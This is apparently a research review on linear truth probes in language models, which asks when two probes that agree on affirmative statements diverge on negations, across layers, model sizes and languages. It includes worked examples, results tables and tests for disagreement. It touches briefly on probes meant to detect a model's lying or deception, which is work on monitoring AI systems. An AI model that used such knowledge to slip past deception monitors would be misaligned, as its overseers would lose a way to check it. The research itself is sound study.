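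A better test leaves a whole domain out of training. A general direction should still work on that domain, but there is no particular reason to expect a sum of narrow directions to. Bürger and colleagues report near-perfect scores on held-out topics, which support a general direction for simple factual statements. The evidence is much weaker for lying, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain in its test. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may fail to detect new kinds of deception.

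They think both positions are partly right, and that a model contains truth directions of many degrees of generality. To find directions of intermediate generality, they removed the linear information about one kind of truth from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred only to some domains, and which ones depended on the kind of truth that had been removed. This is hard to explain with either a single truth direction or a separate one for each domain.

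However, the existence of a general direction doesn't establish that two candidate probes agree, since either may have missed it. On sycophantic lying, two probes with AUROCs of 0.55 could order anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true–false pairs the same way. They might share a single feature that sycophancy doesn't affect, or have nothing in common there.

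## Why do agreeing probes split on negated statements?

Some truth probes fail when "not" is added to a statement, which reverses its truth value but changes little else. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, using only affirmative statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the network on the same kind of statements with "not" inserted, and it failed. Bürger and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann concluded the network had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

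Marks and Tegmark found a pattern behind such failures by plotting LLaMA-2-13B's activations for cities and neg_cities along their main directions of variation. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the affirmative statements in cities is the direction from true to false for the negated statements in neg_cities. The two datasets' false-to-true directions are roughly perpendicular in somewhat deeper layers, such as layer 12, and line up in later ones.

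Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features produce this pattern, truth and a second feature that could be "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association correlates with truth in cities and with falsehood in neg_cities. If the activations vary strongly with association but not with truth, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets. If they vary strongly with truth alone, the directions match, and if they vary strongly with both, the directions are roughly perpendicular.

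### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They approximate a statement's activations as

x ≈ m + tG + tqP,

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q, the polarity, is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector m is the average activation for the topic, calculated separately for its affirmative and negated statements. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

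They fit G and P by least squares. When the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity, the fit reduces to simple averages. Half the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements is G + P for affirmative statements and G − P for negated ones. The average of these two vectors is G, and half their difference is P.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on held-out topics in LLaMA3-8B. Both had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements, but on negated statements G's AUROC was still close to 1 while P's was close to 0. A probe aligned with P would therefore score very well on any affirmative test set, including one about a new topic.

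They also checked whether two directions are enough by applying PCA to the average activations of the true and the false statements in each dataset. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, it took two components to explain slightly more than 60%, and these had cosine similarities of 0.98 with G and 0.97 with P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. But the two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so a probe can also pick up plenty of other variation.

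### Two probes that agree until "not" appears

Take two new probes, A and B, and assume that the topic averages have no effect on their logits. A's weight vector has a dot product of 2 with G and 1 with P, and B's has a dot product of 1 with G and 2 with P:

| Statement | Truth and polarity | x − m | A's logit | B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true, affirmative | G + P | 3 | 3 |
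| Paris is in Japan | false, affirmative | −G − P | −3 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true, negated | G − P | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | false, negated | −G + P | −1 | 1 |

The probes give identical logits to the affirmative statements and opposite logits to the negated ones. On affirmative statements, a probe's two dot products affect its logits only through their sum. Dot products of 3 and 0, or of 0 and 3, would therefore also give logits of 3 and −3. No amount of affirmative training data can distinguish between these probes.

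Real activations also vary for other reasons. Suppose that this adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each probe's logits, and that half the statements of each polarity are true:

| Test set | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Agreement rate | Logit correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.9 |
| Negated | 84% | 16% | 27% | −0.5 |
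| Half of each | 92% | 58% | 63% | 0.67 |

The mixed test set makes the probes look moderately similar, although they are nearly interchangeable on one half and mostly opposed on the other.

The two probes can still agree on some new kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues found that number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along G but not along P, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated. Without the noise, A would give true and false comparisons logits of 2 and −2, and B would give them 1 and −1, so the probes would make the same predictions. A researcher who tested both probes only on cities and number comparisons could therefore miss that one of them fails on negated statements.

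### The split depends on the layer

The formula also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. The mass-mean direction for such statements is proportional to G + P. True negated statements lie at G − P from their average, so their logits are proportional to

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

Whatever the angle between G and P, the probe gives true negated statements lower logits than false ones if P is longer than G. If G is longer, it gives the true ones higher logits, and if the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true from false.

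Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on neg_cities at the same layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements from cities. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on neg_cities was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers this inversion disappeared, and the probes transferred well.

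Poulis and colleagues then estimated how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains:

| Layer | Share explained by G | Share explained by P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, G explained more than P, whose share was falling. If G and P are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. The formula then predicts inversion at layer 7, no separation at layer 12 and correct transfer in later layers. The shares also give the angle between G + P, which separates true from false affirmative statements, and G − P, which does the same for negated statements. The cosine of this angle is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or −0.58, at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and it becomes positive once G is longer than P. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, from opposite to perpendicular to shared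 directions.

Two probes from the same model can therefore behave much like A and B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from layer 7 and one from layer 25 both rank the statements in cities almost perfectly, so they must order nearly all true–false pairs there the same way. On neg_cities, one probe's ranking is almost completely inverted while the other probe transfers well, so they must order most pairs differently.

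Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, and that the two-direction picture reflects a passing stage in the model's processing. But a probe that detected only polarity would give all negated statements about the same logit, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that distinguishes "not in France" from "not in Japan", such as how closely the place is associated with the statement's subject.

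The second claim is plausible for the models they tested, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues found similar two-direction structure in models from several families, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but they examined only one layer per model. For LLaMA3-8B, they chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. G and P happened to be about equally strong at that layer. The formula can still describe the other layers, but with different lengths for G and P.

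### The split depends on the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures come from the language model more than from the probe. They used the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues, trained probes on the affirmative statements of each topic and tested them on the negated versions. They tried four kinds of probe: logistic regression, mass-mean, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the two classes) and a small neural network. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5:

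| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the four kinds of probe performed very similarly. The formula would lead us to expect this, because they all learned from affirmative statements at the same layer, where the main difference between true and false is G + P. Changing the training method is therefore unlikely to reveal a split like the one between A and B, but changing the layer or the training statements might.

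Bao and colleagues infer that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and they reject Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation that the probing method was at fault. The trend across models is suggestive, but the success criterion is lenient. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, although it would be almost useless on negated statements.

They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruction-tuned version, close to where Poulis and colleagues found G and P equally strong. At such a layer, small differences between topics could determine whether the AUROC falls just above or below 0.5, and the same model might pass on more topics a few layers later. For Llama-2-7B, the method for choosing a layer barely worked, because true and false statements separated clearly on only one topic.

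Ying and colleagues' point that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction also applies to negation. At the layer of LLaMA3-8B that Bürger and colleagues studied, a direction learned from affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated statements well, but the general direction G separated true from false across both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right that the classifier had learned something other than truth, but training the same kind of probe on different data can correct this.

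### How a surface cue inverts

A classifier trained only on the wording of statements, without the model's activations, can fail in the same way. Garg trained such classifiers on cities and tested the selected one on neg_cities. Its accuracy was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.37), below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

The selected classifier combined many small decision trees, which allowed it to memorise pairs of cities and countries. This didn't help on new statements from `cities`, because those contain pairs it had not seen. But `neg_cities` repeats every pair from `cities` with "not" inserted and the label reversed. If the classifier had learned that "Paris" together with "France" means "true", it would also classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. A linear classifier, which could not memorise pairs, scored 0.47, close to chance.

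The same reversal happens with any cue that "not" doesn't change. A classifier that relies only on such cues gives a statement and its negation the same verdict, so exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If it classifies 65% of the statements in the cities dataset correctly, it must classify 35% of their negations correctly. Close association and memorised pairs are both cues of this kind, and the likelihood of the text behaves similarly.

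Probes that agree on affirmative statements split on negated ones when only one of them relies mainly on cues that "not" leaves unchanged. If both probes ignore "not", they agree on negated statements exactly as often as on the affirmative versions, but their accuracy inverts. High agreement on negations is therefore not evidence that either probe handles them correctly.

Garg compares the baseline with the mass-mean probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on cities. On neg_cities, the LLaMA-2-13B probe scored 0.75 and the LLaMA-2-70B probe scored 0.37, so the two can agree on at most 62% of the statements. The larger model's lower score doesn't fit the idea that larger models always transfer better across negation. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the 0.37, because if the probe ranked every true statement above every false one, a bad threshold could lower its accuracy only to 0.5.

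The 70B probe's accuracy (0.37) is close to the wording classifier's (0.35), but the two may use different cues. At these accuracies, they could agree on anywhere from 28% to 98% of the statements.

Because neg_cities repeats the pairs from cities, anything a probe has learned about particular pairs lowers its score there. A fairer test would use negated statements about cities that aren't in the training data, or about another topic. But memorisation can't fully explain inversion, because P was also inverted on negated statements from topics that Bürger and colleagues left out when they estimated it.

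### Adding negated statements to the training data

If a fraction f of the training statements is negated and half the statements of each polarity are true, the mass-mean direction is proportional to

G + (1 − 2f)P.

With no negated statements this is G + P, and with equal numbers of both kinds P cancels out. A small number of negated statements may not be enough. With the shares for layer 7 and G and P at right angles, the probe ranks negated statements correctly only if 0.10 is greater than (1 − 2f) × 0.38, so at least 37% of the training statements must be negated. Logistic regression doesn't simply average the statements, so its threshold could be different.

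Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on cities and neg_cities together transferred better than probes trained on cities alone, largely because they did better on negated translations. Garg reports accuracies on negated translations of 0.96 for the mass-mean probe from LLaMA-2-13B and 0.99 for the one from LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 0.50 for the wording baseline. The two probes must therefore agree on at least 95% of these statements. Bürger and colleagues found that adding neg_cities also helped separate true from false statements containing "and" or "or". They found little further improvement when they added such statements to the training data as well.

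The reversed labels may matter more than the word "not". Marks and Tegmark also saw better transfer when they added smaller_than to larger_than, although neither dataset contains "not". In both cases, the added data reverse the relationship between truth and a misleading cue, which makes the cue less useful to the probe.

Adding negations to the training data also made the directions more effective when Marks and Tegmark used them to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false Spanish translations as true. On a scale where 1 is full success, the logistic regression direction's score rose from 0.13 to 0.33, and the mass-mean direction's rose from 0.77 to 0.85. But adding smaller_than to larger_than lowered the mass-mean score from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the probe's accuracy on translations improved. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the drop.

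CCS can use negations without labels if each contrast pair consists of a statement and its negation. After we subtract the average of each half, the formula gives t(G + P) for the affirmative statement and t(−G + P) for the negated one, where t refers to the affirmative statement in both. CCS and PCA classify pairs by the difference, which is 2tG because P cancels out. A and B would therefore agree on every pair, even though they make opposite predictions on every negated statement. So CCS and PCA can agree on such pairs and still disagree on single sentences.

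The consistency term in the CCS loss distinguishes A from B. For the Paris–France pair, A's logits of 3 and −1 give a consistency loss of 0.05, while B's logits of 3 and 1 give 0.47. The term favours probes whose dot product with P is close to zero, a property that a probe needs to handle negation.

In practice, CCS did worse than the supervised methods. Bürger and colleagues trained four methods on affirmative and negated statements from all but one topic and tested them on both kinds of statement from the remaining topic:

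| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 0.7 |
| Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD) | 93.9% | 0.2 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2% | 0.4 |
| CCS | 84.8% | 6.4 |

TTPD, their own method, first estimates G, then finds a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, and uses both to set the threshold. The second direction helps because affirmative and negated statements have different average activations, so they need slightly different thresholds. The average accuracies of TTPD and logistic regression imply that they agree on at least 88.5% of the statements on average across the test sets, including negations.

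The remaining errors have different causes. TTPD's threshold sometimes fails to carry over to a new topic even when G separates true from false. On cities, G had an AUROC of 1.0, but TTPD made about 200 errors, all of them false statements labelled true. Logistic regression has this threshold problem less often, but its direction is more often wrong. The two methods can therefore still disagree after training on negations, and recalibrating their thresholds on the new topic would remove only some of the disagreement.

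## Do probes that agree in English still agree in other languages?

Translating a statement changes nearly every word but, unlike negating it, preserves its truth value, so a probe that tracks truth should classify a statement and its translation the same way. Several research groups have tested probes in more than one language, but they report scores for each probe, not how often two truth probes agree in a second language. There seems to be no published measurement of this agreement.

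### Two comparisons on the same translations

Suppose probes A and B both classify "The city of Paris is in France" and its German translation as true or false. Comparing A's prediction with B's on the German sentence measures agreement between the probes, while comparing A's predictions on the German and English sentences measures A's own consistency across languages.

Two probes can agree without being consistent across languages. If both reversed every prediction in German, they would agree exactly as often as in English. But consistency limits how far agreement can fall. Suppose probes A and B agree on 98% of the English statements, and each makes the same prediction in German as in English for 90% of them. They can disagree in German only where they already disagreed in English or where at least one of them changed its prediction. These cases make up at most 2 + 10 + 10 = 22% of the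 statements, so the probes agree on at least 78% of the German translations.

If the German statements were about different facts, a drop in agreement might only mean that those facts were harder. Matched translations rule this out and allow a paired test. Here is an invented example with 300 facts:

| | Agree in German | Disagree in German | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree in English | 225 | 30 | 255 |
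| Disagree in English | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| Total | 231 | 69 | 300 |

Agreement between the probes falls from 85% to 77%. McNemar's test uses only the 36 facts where agreement changed, of which 30 lost agreement and 6 gained it. If language made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 12 percentage points. Treating the two sets of statements as unrelated would widen it to between 2 and 14.

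Bad translations are a bigger problem for comparing one probe across languages than for comparing two probes in the same language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that some systems translated the company name "Future Shop" into Hindi as "shop of the future". We can still compare two probes on the Hindi sentence, because both get the same input. But if one probe's prediction changes from English to Hindi, the change may be correct, because the sentence now means something else.

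### When the model doesn't know the fact

A model may answer a factual question correctly in some languages but not in others. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali. If the activations for a Bengali statement contain no information about whether it is true, every truth probe will fail on it.

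Two checks help distinguish this from a failure of the probe. The first is to train a new probe on Bengali statements. If it succeeds where the English-trained probe fails, the information was there and the English-trained probe missed it. If it fails too, the cause could still be a bad choice of layer or too few examples. The second check is to ask the model about each fact in both languages and measure agreement separately on the facts it gets right in both. This favours easy facts, so a study should also report agreement on all facts.

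### An early test in German

Bürger and colleagues used DeepL to translate the first 50 statements from each of their six topics into German, along with the negations, 600 sentences in all. A native speaker checked the translations. The researchers then plotted the accuracy of TTPD, logistic regression, mass-mean probing and CCS on the German sentences, with all four trained only on English statements. They describe TTPD as only a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English.

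They also repeated their PCA with the German statements included and found no third large component. True and false German statements therefore seem to differ mainly along the same two directions as English ones, the general direction and the polarity-sensitive one. If so, two probes that disagree on negated English statements should also disagree on negated German ones.

But the PCA could not have shown every effect of language, because Bürger and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average activation, which removes any shift that German text causes in all activations. Such a shift could make two probes disagree, as it could on a new topic, even if both directions separated true from false statements as well in German as in English. TTPD's accuracy suggests that the shift did little harm to that method.

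The test is small, so the results are imprecise. With 50 statements in a dataset, an observed accuracy of 90% has a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%, and the first 50 statements are not a random sample. German is also an easy case, since it is closely related to English and uses nearly the same alphabet. In "Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland", the name of the city is unchanged and the country is easy to recognise, so good transfer to German is weak evidence of good transfer to Hindi or Amharic.

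### Angles between probes in 16 languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a separate logistic regression probe for each of 16 languages. They used machine translations of the cities dataset and Opinion, a set of 1,000 hotel reviews labelled by sentiment, and compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity. On Opinion in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probes had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the English probe at most layers. For languages with little training text, such as Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, the similarities were typically below 0.3. They report the same pattern for cities and the other four models.

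A cosine of 0.6 is good evidence that two probes have something in common, since two random directions in Qwen-1.8B's 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. A low cosine doesn't show that two probes behave differently, and for many of these languages it has a simpler explanation, which is that the probes didn't work. These are some of the accuracies on cities, with each probe tested in its own language:

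| Model | English | German | Chinese | Hindi | Burmese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

A probe that can't classify Tamil statements has no Tamil truth direction to compare with the English one. The 0.39 is too far below 0.5 to be chance on about 300 test statements. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and a random split often puts one in the training data and the other in the test data. A probe that memorised each city's training label would then get the other statement wrong, which may be what happened here.

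Li and colleagues did not test any probe in another language, so we can't tell whether the German and English probes would make the same predictions.

### Scores by training language and test language

The most detailed cross-language scores are for hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model's own answer is wrong. A translated statement keeps its label, but the label on a model's answer can change with the language, because the model may answer the same question correctly in English and incorrectly in Arabic.

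Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, gave six models 772 questions about common misconceptions in English and Arabic, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Their detector is a small neural network. Its inputs describe how activations and attention change from layer to layer and how confident the model was in each word. The table shows AUROC:

| Model | English answers, English-trained | English answers, Arabic-trained | Arabic answers, Arabic-trained | Arabic answers, English-trained |
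|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The two models built mainly for Arabic, ALLaM and SILMA, have the worst transfer from English to Arabic. If SILMA's two detectors were tested on the same Arabic answers, they rank between 22% and 64% of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the same order, so they must disagree on at least a third. Phi-4-mini's two detectors have the same score on Arabic answers, but they could agree on anywhere from 56% to nearly 100% of the pairs.

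For the transfer tests, Alansari and colleagues rescaled each input separately in the two languages so that it had the same distribution in both. This removes shifts that affect all answers in a language. A detector transferred without this correction might do worse.

Datta and colleagues covered languages with fewer resources. They asked four models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and trained small neural networks on the models' internal activity at the first word of the answer. These are approximate AUROCs for questions about capitals, averaged over the four models, for the version that uses attention. The first row is calculated from the average percentage drops they report:

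| Trained on | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The test language only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The English-trained detectors perform close to chance in three of the four languages. The second row shows that the models' activity contained usable information, so the models alone don't explain the failure. The detectors trained on all five languages did nearly as well as those trained on the test language, just as a truth probe trained on many domains can match specialised probes.

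But truth probes might behave differently from hallucination detectors. The models' accuracy on capitals fell from 77% in English to about 30% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When a model doesn't know a capital in Urdu, a hallucination detector can still work by picking up the model's uncertainty, but a truth probe has no signal for whether a statement about that capital is true.

Datta and colleagues used the last layer, which may also have contributed to the poor transfer. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) tested probes that predict whether a model knows an answer. In its account, models converge in the middle and mid-upper layers on a representation shared between languages, then switch back to the original language to write the output. Two probes that agree across languages at a middle layer might therefore disagree at the last.

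That work also found that probes trained in high-resource languages transferred poorly to low-resource ones, while probes trained in languages such as Khmer had the best relative transfer. This could mean that the features that work for Khmer also exist in English but not the reverse. However, if a probe scores low in its own language, its score has less room to fall in other languages, which makes its relative transfer look better.

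Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, translated both the questions and the answers, so the labels stayed the same, as they would for a truth probe. With Mistral-7B, their detector's AUROC on one dataset was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. They do not make clear whether they trained the detector on English alone, so it is uncertain how much of this performance is due to transfer between languages.

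*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) comes closest to comparing two probes. It trains one hallucination probe on Hindi and another on English, then tests both on Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages. It measures AUROC, but the same predictions could also be used to calculate how often the two probes agree.

### How much do the model's own answers vary?

If a model's belief changes with the language, a probe that tracks that belief should change its prediction too. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, gave eight models the same 13,844 multiple-choice questions in 20 languages. They measured how similar each model's answers were across languages using CAPA, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and takes confidence into account.

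Larger and more accurate models were more consistent (correlations of about 0.79 for both size and accuracy), and consistency was higher for science and maths than for other subjects. One model's answers in two languages tended to be more similar than two models' answers in the same language, but when similarity was measured with Cohen's kappa instead of CAPA, the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest Qwen model (p = 0.06).

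These values come from four-option questions, so they can't be used directly as a baseline for truth probes, but the same calculation on true/false statements would give one. Suppose the model gives the same answer in English and Swahili for 80% of the facts. A probe whose predictions match across the two languages for 80% of the facts may then be tracking the model's belief perfectly. If its predictions match for 98%, the probe may instead be detecting something that translation leaves unchanged, such as a familiar place name.

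Results across languages also depend on the choice of facts. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about misconceptions, professionally translated into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Models handled questions about universal knowledge better across languages than questions that depend on place or time. The researchers also found machine translation good enough to extend such tests to more languages.

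### What grammaticality probes add to the method

Researchers have also trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These probes don't measure truth, but the experiments have the same structure and some cover more languages.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained one such probe in each of 17 languages and tested it in the other 16. Transfer was worse between languages with more different grammar (r = −0.66). But four probes did no better than chance in their own language, and those four languages were among the five most different from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47. This could mean that the failed probes had inflated the correlation, but removing them also narrows the range of differences between languages, which weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.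 *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) establishes that probes beat chance within each language before testing transfer. Truth probes need the same check, as the Tamil probe shows.

The 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs, but these are not independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. In a related experiment, Rahbar added each probe's direction to the model's activations and found that the effect seemed to weaken with distance between languages. Treating every pair as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006, while treating the languages as independent gave 0.155. Similarly, testing ten truth probes in 16 languages would give 720 agreement rates, but only 16 languages to generalise from.

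*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares an English-trained grammaticality probe with the probability that the model assigns to each sentence. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for probability. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. Truth probes should also be compared with this baseline, because the probability of the text might be enough to explain why two probes agree in Hindi, for example.

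## On which statements do the probes disagree, and what does that show?

If two probes agree on 93% of the statements, the other 7% make up the disagreement region. These statements often show what one of the probes detects instead of truth.

### The shape of the region

Each linear probe has a boundary, the flat surface in activation space where its logit is zero. Two probes disagree about statements whose activations lie on the "true" side of one boundary and the "false" side of the other. These activations lie in the slab between the boundaries if the boundaries are parallel, and in two opposite wedges if they cross.

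A plot of one probe's logits against the other's contains the same information as a drawing in all 8,192 dimensions would. The probes disagree on the statements in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants.

If the probes disagree in a slab, they have the same direction but different thresholds. All the disagreements then go one way, because the stricter probe never outputs "true" for a statement that the other labels "false". If they disagree in wedges, the disagreements go both ways. Suppose that, out of 1,000 statements, only A outputs "true" for 100 and only B does for 40. Different thresholds could explain why A outputs "true" more often, but not why B outputs "true" for 40 statements that A labels "false".

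To test for threshold disagreement, we can set both thresholds so that each probe labels the same share of the statements "true", then count the disagreements again. If 80 of the 140 disagreements remain, the thresholds were responsible for the other 60. The share should be close to the expected share of true statements. If only a fifth of the statements are true and we make both probes label half of them "true", the thresholds fall among the false statements, where the ranking may be mostly noise. Repeating the test within each topic also removes shifts that affect a whole topic.

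We can test whether the two probes' directions disagree by counting the pairs of statements they rank in opposite orders. Thresholds don't affect this count, so if it is zero, every disagreement comes from the thresholds. Noise in the weights also reverses some pairs, and we can estimate how many by training two probes on separate halves of one dataset and counting the pairs they reverse.

Some probes standardise their inputs by subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These probes need a further check because both numbers can change on new data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores deception probes on new kinds of lie twice, once with the training data's means and standard deviations and once with the new data's. New means only move the threshold, but new standard deviations change how much each activation counts, so they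 can also change the ranking of statements. If two probes disagree only when the training values are used, the scale of the activations has shifted, and the probes' learned weights may still be compatible.

### Sorting the statements

The next step is to divide all the statements into groups and compare the disagreement rate in each. Counts alone can mislead, since a large group may contain most of the disagreements even if its disagreement rate is no higher than average.

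| Sort by | How | What a high rate may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | affirmative or negated | one probe relies on a cue that "not" leaves unchanged |
| Topic | subject or source dataset | a shifted threshold, or a shortcut that works for some topics |
| Text likelihood | the model's probability for the text, separately for true and false statements | one probe follows probable text |
| Confidence | the smaller of the two logits, ignoring sign, in standard deviations | near zero, noise or thresholds; far from zero, different directions |

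When the probes disagree on a statement, a good first check is how far each logit is from zero. If the logits are 0.1 and −0.1, the statement is close to both probes' boundaries, and a small change in either probe could remove the disagreement. If the logits have opposite signs and are each two standard deviations from zero, the probes are more likely to be using different information.

Negation and likelihood overlap, so it helps to examine them together. For negated Spanish translations, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.89 between truth and the log probability of the text. A high disagreement rate on these statements could come from the word "not" or from likelihood, and telling which requires negated statements with unusual likelihoods.

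Long statements are less probable because they contain more tokens. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens, and a high value means the model assigns the tokens low probability on average. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a reworded statement is, and examines how the separation between true and false statements degrades as perplexity rises. Two probes may therefore disagree more on high-perplexity text because both become less accurate, even if neither tracks likelihood.

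A search through many properties will turn up some differences by chance, so a pattern found in one half of the statements should be checked on the other half.

### A character's opinion

The Alice experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how a topic can expose a rival feature. They gave Chinchilla-70B the task of choosing between two topics for short texts from DBpedia, which has fourteen categories such as company, animal and film. The prompt began with examples in which Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism.

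Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes from different starting weights and tested them on a set of texts, half of which were about companies. They set each probe's sign using only the other half, so the choice of sign couldn't hide an inversion on the company texts.

The CCS probes performed well on the other thirteen categories, but on companies they split into two groups, with almost half predicting Alice's wrong answer. In the ideal case, two probes from different groups disagree on every text about a company and agree on all other texts. If 24 of the 50 probes predict Alice's answer, 624 of the 1,225 possible pairs have one probe from each group.

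PCA and k-means (which divides the activations into two clusters) both stayed accurate on companies. But a plot of the activations shows four clusters, separated by chosen topic and by whether the text is about a company. So the modified prompt changed the activations that these methods use, which can't be seen from their accuracy alone.

The pattern of disagreement may have several explanations. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion and a probe that reverses the right answer for companies give the same predictions here. To distinguish them, one could keep the probes fixed and change the prompt so that Alice dislikes animals instead. If the disagreements move to texts about animals, the probe tracks Alice's opinion.

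In a version where the prompt states Alice's opinion of each film review, the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar doubt about this result, since a probe would make the same predictions if it only detected whether the text used the same word, "positive" or "negative", both times.

### A random word

Sorting by one property at a time can miss a rival feature completely. Take one of the CCS probes that separated "Banana" from "Shed" in the film reviews. Suppose that it calls every "Shed" review positive and every "Banana" review negative, and compare it with a probe that always gets the sentiment right:

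| | Ends in "Shed" | Ends in "Banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | agree | disagree |
| Negative review | disagree | agree |

The disagreement rate is 50% for "Shed", for "Banana", for positive reviews and for negative reviews, so neither property alone predicts disagreement. Together they predict it exactly, because the rate is either 0% or 100% for each combination of the two. We can find such patterns without labels by grouping statements by both a property and one probe's verdict.

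In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in more natural data. They used LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about correctness and applied a range of prompting and probing methods. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

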